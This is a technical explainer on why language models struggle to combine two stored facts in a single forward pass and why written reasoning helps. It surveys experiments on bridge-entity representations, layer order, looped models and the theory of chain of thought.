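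After fine-tuning, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly, and its loss was well below that for random answers when the answers were right. No training document could have connected Nadia with Odersky, so the model must have combined a fact from fine-tuning with a separate fact from pretraining in a single forward pass.

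The model scored 20 per cent, but it knew both facts for only roughly 64 per cent of the questions (0.99 × 0.65). It therefore combined them in a little under a third of the cases where it could have, which leaves a gap of about 70 per cent, compared with close to 100 per cent for two invented facts. The 70 per cent figure is an estimate from averages, and accuracy varied a lot between kinds of question.

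The difference is hard to explain. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from how a model represents the bridge entity. In preliminary experiments, they found that the difference did not come from the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data or the use of paraphrases. The fact about Nadia was also fine-tuned, so it isn't enough to say that models store fine-tuned facts in a form they can't combine. The researchers had also tried to fix the failure by changing which layers stored which fact and by training the model to work out the bridge entity internally, but neither worked.

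One of the models that failed with two invented facts could sometimes do latent two-hop reasoning when it already knew the bridge entity well. The experiment therefore shows how an artificial set-up can mislead, since anyone who had seen only the result for two invented facts would have concluded that these models cannot do such reasoning at all.

### Right answers from shortcuts

Using real facts carries the opposite risk. A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts, because it has memorised the answer to the whole question or can guess it from part of the question.

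Guessing from part of a question is the easier of these to detect. The collection that Balesni and colleagues used includes the question "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" An experimenter can drop the band and ask who founded the record label, or drop the label and ask who founded The Centurians. Neither version gives enough information to work out the answer. If the model still produces the right name, it is relying on a popular guess or a loose association with the band, so the researchers excluded such questions.

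This filter can miss cases where the model answers without doing two hops, because it has read the question somewhere or has read one document that joins the band to the founder. The model may still need the complete question to recall the answer, so it fails when half the question is removed, and the filter doesn't exclude the case.

With the filter in place, Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models from the Claude, Llama, GPT and Qwen families, the newest from 2025. They excluded models that always reason in writing before answering. They drew 1,500 questions for each combination of model and question type, and reported results only where the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly, as is done when measuring the compositionality gap. All the models did considerably better with written steps than without.

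Without written steps, the models' success varied widely by type of question. The researchers grouped the questions by the two relations that each one joined, for example from a person to their country of citizenship and from there to its head of state. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Llama models, got no direct answers right in about half of these categories. With written steps, most of the models had at least partial success in most categories, though Qwen 2.5 was an exception. If a model had a general ability to chain facts in a forward pass, its success without written steps would probably be more even across categories. The researchers speculate that the direct successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining, but they did not test this.

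### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The questions Greenblatt published in 2026 join unrelated facts, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct, with and without filler (irrelevant tokens after the question, here the numbers from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
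|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4** (2025) | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** (2025) | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 3.9 per cent on three hops, even in its best setting. The newer models did clearly better than GPT-4 on two hops, and Gemini 3 Pro also did clearly better on three. On four hops, every model tested was at or near chance.

The 60 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro depends on the filler. Counting to 300 states no facts, so the model still has to recall and combine the relevant facts internally, and the first word it writes is still the answer. But the extra tokens give the network more positions at which to process the question in parallel. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. If "direct answer" is read strictly, to mean that the prompt contains only the question and some worked examples, 46 per cent is the better figure.

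Gemini 3 Pro may also not always have been answering directly, because users cannot switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt got round this by starting the model's reply for it and marking every response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model might still have produced reasoning that wasn't returned. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10 per cent, partly because the model still failed at four hops, which written reasoning would have made easy.

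The choice of facts also changed the scores. On a subset of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at remembering who won awards, and the subset left out those questions. A score for "two-hop reasoning" therefore partly measures how well a model remembers the particular facts, and the ranking of two models can depend on which facts the experimenter chooses.

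Gemini 3 Pro's 60 per cent score means that its compositionality gap was at most 40 per cent, and smaller if it lacked some of the facts. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it correctly answered 96.8 per cent of the whole question set, which included four-hop questions. Given how well it knew the single facts, combining them perfectly would have scored about 99 per cent, so writing repaired nearly all of its failures to combine facts.

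A later result suggests that direct answers have kept improving. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, reports that Opus 4.7 scored above 50 per cent on questions with five and six hops, after adjusting the scores to a common scale. Its questions were different from Greenblatt's, so we can't infer a trend by comparing its scores directly with his near-chance results for four hops.

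### Two facts at once, or one after the other

In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and set up two questions on a forecasting site to test this. The easier one asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

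By the time of Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the easier question right in all 128 attempts. On the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without, and Opus 4.5 never succeeded. Greenblatt thinks Gao's prediction was wrong, and on those two questions it was. But when Greenblatt wrote many more questions of the harder kind, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 36 per cent correctly, so its result on the original question had overstated its ability.

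The same happened to Opus 4.5 on a larger scale. With each problem repeated five times, it could recall two numbers and add them correctly in one forward pass 85.7 per cent of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent, even though it knows the periodic table. A model can recall both numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. Opus 4.5 had much more trouble with this second kind of step, where it had to use a result it had just worked out.

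## Why can a model hold two facts and still fail to combine them in one pass?

The most likely reason is that the model has the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in the wrong form. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to output the name "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace in the same pass, it needs a representation of Hay that can start a second lookup, and learning the first fact doesn't produce one. Researchers have also proposed that the second lookup starts too late in the network, and that fine-tuning stores facts in layers where the reasoning can't use them. These explanations overlap, and most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

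### Does the second lookup start too late?

If a model computes in layer 20 that Russ's spouse is Hay, only the layers above 20 can retrieve Hay's birthplace. If the model stores the birthplace only in layer 10, it can't retrieve that fact in the same pass, because layer 10 has already run.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters for this problem. They generated 82,020 two-hop queries about real entities, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they discarded the queries it could answer with part of the wording missing. They then compared the queries the model got right with its integration failures.

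To see when a model had identified the bridge entity, the researchers recorded the model's representation of "Imagine" after a given layer. They then ran the model on an unrelated prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and replaced the representation of the final name in the list with the recorded one. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, its representation of "Imagine" already contained him at that layer.

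The bridge entity appeared in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly, and it was usually early. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the query. This fits the idea that a slow first lookup leaves too few useful layers for the second. But the delay was only 0.2 of a layer in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

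Biran and colleagues also tried to repair the failures, using a method they call back-patching. They took a representation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position in the same query, and let the pass continue, so that the model's partial result went through some of the layers a second time. For up to 66 per cent of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit, because finding a choice that works requires knowing the answer.

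Models fail more often than they should if layer order were the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model stores its facts evenly across its layers, the two facts will be in the right order about half the time, so the model should answer about 50 per cent of two-hop questions directly, or more if it stores some facts in several places. But their models scored at chance when they had to combine two invented facts.

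They also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. They first trained it on who married whom, updating only layers 0 to 12. Then they trained it on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions, updating every layer. They ran this sequence twice so that the model would not forget the earlier stages. Its loss on the test questions fell slightly, but the accuracy of its direct answers stayed at chance.

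The experiment was imperfect because training in stages made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the last stage could have moved some facts to other layers. But the model could still recall many of the facts, so the right order should have raised its score well above chance if nothing else was wrong.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Layer order is also less strict than the example of Russ and Hay suggests. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same technique as Biran and colleagues to test two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions with up to four hops.

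On two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the question at layer 10.1, as expected. On four-hop questions, however, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, which appeared at layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model worked strictly along the chain.

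Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many facts associated with the question's words, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. To see whether this early recall affects the output, they corrupted parts of the model's internal state and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers lowered that probability more at the end of the question than at the name the question starts from. In Llama 3 8B, a stronger model, the end of the question mattered much less.

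This looks more like an informed guess than reasoning through four facts. Liu and colleagues sorted their questions by whether the model knew the single facts, which doesn't exclude answers it could guess from part of the question. Their result therefore shows that a model can get a long question right without finding the entities in order, but not that it can look up Hay's birthplace before it has found Hay. They saw no inversion in the two-hop questions.

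### The bridge entity as an answer and as a starting point

Balesni and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure, which is that the bridge entity plays a different role in each fact. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training shapes its internal representation of Hay so that the network outputs the word "Hay". When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it starts from the word "Hay" in the text. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the first kind of representation as if it were the second, which it never had to do when training on the separate facts.

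They tried to get round this by training the model to find the bridge entity internally. They added an extra term to the loss:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting words, L_aux measures how badly the model represents the bridge entity, and c sets the weight of L_aux. The extra term applies to the representation after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In one version, the network had to be able to output "Hay" from that representation. In the other, the representation had to resemble the list of numbers the network starts from when it reads "Hay".

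Neither version helped. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The model had apparently memorised the bridge entity for each training question and had not learned to find new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly if it had represented Hay in the right form.

### A small model with a complete record of its training

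Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the role problem in an eight-layer model they trained from scratch. The model learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, where each fact linked one entity to another by one of 200 relations. The training data stated every fact on its own and also contained 273,600 two-hop questions with direct answers. The researchers built these questions from 95 per cent of the facts, which this report calls the practised facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only as standalone statements.

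All the test questions were new combinations, and the results depended on which facts they used.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 per cent |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80 per cent |
| Practised | Unpractised | Almost zero |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost zero |

The model could state the unpractised facts correctly, but it could not use them as the second step, even after 3.5 million training steps. It could use them as the first step, though it took much longer to learn this than to combine two practised facts.

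This pattern may explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no success with two invented facts but some success when the invented fact about Nadia's favourite language led to a real one about Scala. The invented couples match the last row of the table, since both test facts appeared in training only on their own. In Nadia's case, only the first fact was new. If pretraining had trained Llama to use facts about Scala as a second step, Nadia's case would match the second row, where the model usually succeeds. Nobody has tested this, and testing it would be difficult without knowing what Llama's pretraining text contained.

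Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the problem was in the first lookup or the second. By layer 5, the model had a representation of the bridge entity, which they replaced with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact. For example, if the question was about Russ's spouse, Hay, they could replace the representation of Hay derived from that fact with one derived from a fact about someone else's neighbour. If the model still gave the right answer, it represented Hay in a similar way regardless of which fact it had used.

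Early in training, these swaps usually made the model fail. Later, swaps from practised facts began to work, and at the same time the model began to combine practised facts in new ways. Swaps from unpractised facts began to work later still, as the model began to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. So the model learned to find the bridge entity from either kind of fact. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the representation with random noise, which confirms that the model relied on that representation.

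That leaves the second lookup. When the model answers a single-fact question such as where Hay was born, the lower layers find "Showing", and the upper layers only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the model doesn't have Hay until layer 5, so the upper layers must look up the birthplace. They learn to do this only for practised facts, because the lower layers had always found the answer first for unpractised ones.

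Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the output of the last layer from the output of layer 5 with a single matrix W:

h_last ≈ W h_5

A matrix like this can convert an answer from one format to another, but it can't fetch information from elsewhere in the question. The prediction was almost perfect for single-fact questions and considerably worse for two-hop questions. Blocking attention to the entity in layers 6 to 8 barely changed accuracy on single-fact questions, but blocking attention to the bridge entity in those layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

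The role problem and the order problem are therefore closely connected in this model. It has stored Hay's birthplace, but in layers that have already run by the time it identifies Hay as the person the question is about. This may also be why forcing the layer order didn't help Llama. Balesni and colleagues trained layers 12 to 24 on sentences containing the name "Hay", so those layers learned to start from a name in the text, not from an entity the model had just inferred.

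### Using the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, feeding the facts directly into layer 6 as internal representations and using no two-hop questions. The model's accuracy improved substantially on the questions it had failed. This is good evidence that the upper layers were the problem, since the model already knew the facts and the training changed only how those layers could use them.

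In the second, the researchers trained a new model whose top four layers had the same weights as its bottom four. This is called a looped model because information passes through the same four layers twice. The model can look up the second time anything it learns to look up the first time, provided that the bridge entity returns in a form these layers can use. Training pushed the model to meet that condition. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the representation of the bridge entity at layer 5 and that of the same entity at layer 1 when it was named in the question. Cosine similarity is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

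The looped model scored 97 per cent on questions where only the second fact was unpractised and 84 per cent where both were. An appendix gives the second figure as about 60 per cent; deeper looped models did better, which may explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with facts about real people from Wikidata, a public database, the looped model scored 79 and 66 per cent respectively.

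These models are small, and their training data contained about seven two-hop questions for every practised fact. Zhang and colleagues chose a densely connected part of Wikidata to get a similar ratio, and cite an estimate that the ratio is about 0.5 in an ordinary collection of multi-hop questions. So looping helps a model use facts it has never combined, but the model still needs a lot of practice at combining other facts. Zhang and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who trained models on written intermediate steps in the same artificial setting and found that they scored nearly 100 per cent even when both facts were unpractised.

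### Are the facts in the wrong layers?

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning stores a new fact in early or late layers, while the model reasons in the middle ones. The model can recite the fact but can't use it in a longer chain of reasoning.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on obscure facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, 1,000 facts at a time. Two of these facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models knew about 4 to 6 per cent of the facts before training and could recite at least 97 per cent afterwards. The researchers then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered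 7.8 per cent of the biomedical questions correctly.

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a technique called self-patching:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-hop question and record its representation of "embryo" after one layer, for example layer 21.
2. Run the same question again, and at another layer, for example layer 14, replace the representation of "embryo" with the recorded one.
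3. Let the remaining layers finish the pass, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The procedure adds no outside information, because the recorded numbers come from the same model working on the same question. If moving them produces the right answer, the model already had useful information in the wrong place. The table gives the percentage of biomedical chaining questions that each Qwen 2.5 model got right.

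| Model size | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Patch from an unrelated question | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B** | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| **3B** | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| **7B** | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

In the last column, Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. They call this an oracle result because they had to know the right answer to tell whether a pair had worked, so none of these models could achieve that score in use. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers, so each question had 784 pairs that could solve it, and the best pair could differ from one question to the next.

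With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. The patches from unrelated questions check for this, and they helped much less. But in that control, the researchers put each representation back only into the layer it came from, which allowed just 28 attempts per question. The larger number of attempts may therefore account for part of the difference between the last two columns.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. The model had one attempt at writing out its steps, and the researchers marked it wrong if it left out the label "Answer:" before its answer. They had also fine-tuned it only on short answers to single questions, the kind of training that weakened Llama's written reasoning in experiments by Balesni and colleagues. On an easier task, finding a gene that two drugs have in common, asking Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write out its steps lowered its score from 79.3 to 24.3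 per cent. That suggests the fine-tuned model had trouble with the written format, so the table isn't evidence that moving information inside a network works better than writing it down.

The successful patches moved representations from both early and late layers into the middle layers. If the model's only problem were finding the bridge entity too late, moving an early representation forward should not help, because the representation skips layers and so gets less processing. Some of the information was evidently available early but had not reached the middle layers in a usable form.

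Dai and colleagues also followed the process during training. They taught each model only the facts for one question, and some models eventually learned to combine them. When Llama 3.1 8B had just memorised the facts, it could answer the two-hop question without help in 12 per cent of 26 such runs, but at least one patch gave the right answer in 73 per cent. In some runs, more patches worked as training went on, until the model needed none, while in others this spread stopped early. The researchers think it stopped because once a model can recite the facts, its loss is close to zero and training hardly changes the weights.

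### Training the middle layers to match the late ones

If a useful representation is in a late layer, training could make the middle layers produce it too. Dai and colleagues did this by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_answer + λ × ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L_answer is the usual loss on the answer to a single-fact question. The other term measures the distance between the first entity's ("embryo") representation halfway up the network and its representation three-quarters of the way up. Training adjusts the middle layer to match the later one, not the reverse, and λ sets how strongly. The method is called self-distillation because one part of the model serves as the teacher for another.

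With λ at 1, accuracy on chaining questions rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for the 3B model. The Llama models gained less, going from 8.9 to 10.6 per cent at 1 billion parameters and from 13.2 to 15.7 per cent at 3 billion. The method used no patching and no knowledge of the right answers. Both Qwen models still failed on more than four questions in five and scored far below the oracle result. Using the same pair of layers for every question recovers only a small part of the improvement possible with the best pair for each question.

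### Testing the form of the bridge entity in pretrained models

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests the role explanation more directly, using pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models on changed facts, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked them who is the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the new facts and could already recall most of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is, but they answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the change, when they were combining facts from pretraining, they answered 51 to 54 per cent correctly.

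Fine-tuning had mostly taught the models to name the bridge entity. In 25 to 56 per cent of their mistakes, they gave the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

Shi then recorded how the original model represented "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Inserting this representation into the fine-tuned model at the end of the phrase describing the person's country raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Accuracy was at most 20 per cent when Shi inserted the old country or an unrelated entity instead. The experimenter has to supply the right bridge entity, so the model isn't doing the first step by itself. But the result shows that the model can still do the second step if it has the bridge entity in the form it would get from reading the name.

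Fine-tuning doesn't produce that form. Shi compared the model's representation of "the country of citizenship" of the person, as it processed the longer question, with its representations of the old and new countries. Near the top of Qwen 2.5 7B, it was closer to the new country in only 38 per cent of cases after fine-tuning, even though the model could output "Japan" when asked directly.

When Shi added a loss term that pulled the representation towards the form the model gets from reading the name, accuracy rose to 71 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and above 60 per cent in the other two models. The self-distillation method of Dai and colleagues did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, and it damaged the models' knowledge of unrelated facts. The two loss terms that Balesni and colleagues tried didn't help either. All these methods are meant to move the right information into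 the middle layers, so Shi's results suggest that the information also has to be in the right form.

Shi is the only author of this preprint and compared a new method of their own with other people's, so the comparison needs repeating. Shi's experiment also differs from the one by Dai and colleagues, who taught their models 1,000 unfamiliar facts at once. Shi changed one case at a time, and the model already had a fact that could compete with the new one.

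### The same missing link in reversal

The three explanations are mostly compatible. A model has to finish the first lookup before it starts the second, the remaining layers have to be able to do the second lookup, and the bridge entity has to reach them in a form they can use. Back-patching can't isolate which condition a model failed to meet, because moving a representation to an earlier layer gives it more layers to pass through and also brings it to the layers that normally look facts up. The role explanation has the best support because a correct layer order didn't help Llama, while giving a model the bridge entity in the right form did help in Shi's experiment.

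It also resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal failure, which is that a model's representations of Hay as a subject and as an answer don't match. In a two-hop question, the first fact leads to Hay as an answer, and the second starts from Hay as a subject. In small models, the same kind of repair works for both failures, because looping pushes an entity's two representations to match. Wang and Sun's change to their network did the same.

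But matching the two forms of Hay solves more of the two-hop problem than of the reversal problem. Once a model can treat the answer "Hay" as a subject, it can use the connection from Hay to Showing that it learned from the second fact. The reverse question requires a connection from Hay back to Russ, and the training sentence taught the model only the connection from Russ to Hay.

None of these studies examined the internals of a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, which can answer many two-hop questions directly. It may have more layers in which to do the second lookup, or more facts may have appeared as second steps in its pretraining data. The experiments on small models make both explanations plausible but can't show which is right.

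## Why does writing the steps out help?

Writing the steps out helps with two-hop questions mainly because it puts the result of the first step into the text. Once the model has written "Hay", it reads the name as it would in any sentence and can recall Hay's birthplace in the form in which it learned that fact. Written reasoning also improves answers to questions that need only one fact. The extra tokens give the model more computation, and related facts in the text make the answer easier to recall.

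### One question, token by token

Balesni and colleagues trained their models to answer questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" with sentences like "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." The model writes such a sentence with one forward pass per token:

1. The first passes write "The person Russ is married to,". They only rearrange the question, but the text now ends with words that came just before "Hay" in training.
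2. The next pass writes "Hay". The model has recalled one fact, in the direction in which it learned it.
3. The program adds "Hay" to the text and runs the network again. The first layer receives the list of numbers that stands for "Hay" in every text, exactly as if a user had typed the name.
4. A few more passes write "was born in", which takes no stored fact.
5. The next pass starts from a text that ends "Hay, was born in" and writes "Showing". The model learned this fact from sentences such as "Hay was born in Showing", so it is recalling it in nearly the same words.

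When the model writes the steps out, no pass has to recall more than one fact. The second lookup begins in a new pass, so it can use every layer. It also starts from a name in the text, which avoids the mismatch between Hay as an answer and Hay as a starting point. But the model has to choose one name to write, and if it writes the wrong spouse, the later passes look up the wrong person's birthplace.

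Written steps also make training more informative. Balesni and colleagues note that the loss on a direct answer depends only on whether "Showing" is right, so a model can lower it by memorising the answer. When the training text includes the steps, the loss also depends on whether "Hay" is right.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, observed this division of work inside DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, as it solved small systems of equations. They used the logit lens, which shows the token a network would predict if it stopped at a given layer. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. When it answered directly, all the values appeared in a single pass, the earlier ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. This shows written steps spreading a calculation over several passes, but it doesn't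 show how a model recalls stored facts, because the equations were in the prompt.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Writing the steps out also helps for a statistical reason, unrelated to layers. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the observation that a document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital, and the capital's page describes its climate, but the country's page seldom describes the capital's climate. A model trained on these pages gets plenty of practice at going from France to Paris and from Paris to an oceanic climate, but very little at going directly from France to the climate of its capital.

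Let A be what the question gives, B the intermediate step and C the answer. If A carries no information about C beyond what B already carries, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over all possible values of B. Suppose A is rain upstream, B is a high river and C is a cancelled ferry. It rains on half of all days. The river is high on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. The operator cancels the ferry on 80 per cent of days when the river is high and 20 per cent of days when it isn't. After rain, the probability of a cancellation is

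0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If a model has read about rain and rivers, and about rivers and ferries, but never about rain and ferries, it has no data for a direct estimate. The best it can do is use the overall cancellation rate, which is 0.5.

Going through the river helps even if the model has learned the other two relations imperfectly. Suppose it pulls every estimate a fifth of the way towards 0.5. It then puts the chance of a high river after rain at 0.82, and the chances of a cancellation at 0.74 and 0.26. Chaining these gives

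0.74 × 0.82 + 0.26 × 0.18 ≈ 0.65

This is 0.09 below the true value, whereas the direct estimate is 0.24 below it.

When a model reasons in writing, it states one value of B, such as "the river is high", and continues from there, so approximating the whole sum takes several runs. In the experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, averaging one or two runs was less accurate than a direct estimate, but averaging more than three was more accurate. Russ has only one spouse, so the sum for his question has a single term and one run is enough.

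Prystawski and colleagues prove that chaining has lower bias than direct estimation in a simplified case. The variables form a chain, the training data contain only neighbouring pairs, and the loss includes a penalty that pulls the model's estimates towards equal probabilities. The proof also assumes a symmetry in the probabilities that the ferry example has. Its main step resembles the argument about reversal. The data never pair two distant variables, so the loss has no term that rewards the right relation between them, and only the penalty shapes the direct estimate.

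The proof lets the model be any probability distribution, so nothing it learns about neighbours carries over to distant pairs. In a real neural network, the same weights produce both estimates, so some of the learning might carry over. To test this, the researchers trained small ten-layer transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. They kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing together in training, then asked the models to estimate one variable in a pair from the other.

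Writing out intermediate variables made these estimates more accurate, even when the model chose the variables itself. But it helped only under certain conditions:

- **The training samples have to group variables that influence each other.** When the researchers grouped them according to the structure of a different network, the models learned no reliable steps to chain.
- **The question has to join things that the training data keep apart.** For pairs that had appeared together, direct estimates were already almost perfect.
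- **The intermediate variables have to be relevant.** Writing out irrelevant ones was no better than answering directly.

When direct estimates failed, they drifted towards the answer's overall frequency, as in the ferry example. This fits the results for the invented couples, where Balesni and colleagues found no sign that the models favoured the right city. The statistical account also fits their finding that Llama could answer some questions directly when both facts had appeared in one document. It explains why training on separate facts does little to make a model connect Russ with Showing, but it doesn't explain what stops the network from making the connection itself during a forward pass.

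### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some theorems show that writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve in one pass. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer, although they may get wider. A transformer's number of layers is also fixed, so a single pass can only solve problems in TC⁰.

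*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this changes with the number of written steps. The table gives the paper's results for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| **None** | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| **About log n** | At most slightly more: problems that need very little working memory |
| **Proportional to n** | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly some harder ones |
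| **Polynomial in n** (such as n² or n³) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track the order of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. A transformer that writes the new order after each move only has to work out one move per pass. If it has to give the final order immediately, it must combine all the moves within its fixed number of layers.

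Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can do so if it writes out the expression again after each simplification. Feng and colleagues say this increases the "effective depth", because each new token passes through all the layers again.

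These theorems assume an idealised transformer and depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists accept, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. He and colleagues tested the pattern on a task much like the cup task. Small transformers trained to write each intermediate result solved inputs of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written results before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

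However, the theorems don't explain why models fail at two-hop questions. They show that for any number of layers, there is some input length at which the model must fail. The question about Russ never needs more than two lookups, and a network with a few dozen layers has enough layers for both. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and sometimes combined the invented fact about Nadia with a real one in a single pass. The eight-layer model that Zhang and colleagues trained combined its practised facts perfectly.

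The theorems don't explain the repair either. He and colleagues prove that running a transformer any fixed number of times still gives a shallow circuit, so writing steps out changes the model's power only if the number of steps grows with the input. Writing one spouse's name takes a few extra passes, however many couples the model has learned about, so by this measure a model that writes "Hay" is no more powerful than one that answers directly. Depth could still limit questions with many hops, but the theorems don't give the number of hops at which a particular model runs out of layers.

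### Questions with no steps to write out

Gekhman and colleagues studied questions that need only one stored fact, so there is no bridge entity to write down. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can switch written reasoning on or off. The weights are the same either way, so both settings draw on the same stored knowledge. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions of which about 90 per cent need a single fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions about the maker of a product, a musician's label, the author of a book or a person's spouse.

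The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p, the chance that one attempt is correct, is 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including the right answer. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts, k, grows, because the model would eventually produce the same answers without reasoning.

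Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and sometimes nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score. The advantage often grew as the number of attempts increased, up to 100. Less capable models gained more. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning didn't help more with questions marked as complex than with simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a firm comparison. The benefit seems to come from better recall rather than from breaking the question into parts.

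Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
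| **"Let me think." repeated** | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| **The model's own reasoning** | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the others, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows. But meaningless filler seems to account for most of the improvement on a single attempt. It did less well over many attempts, and no amount of it matched real reasoning on a score that gives more weight to larger values of k.

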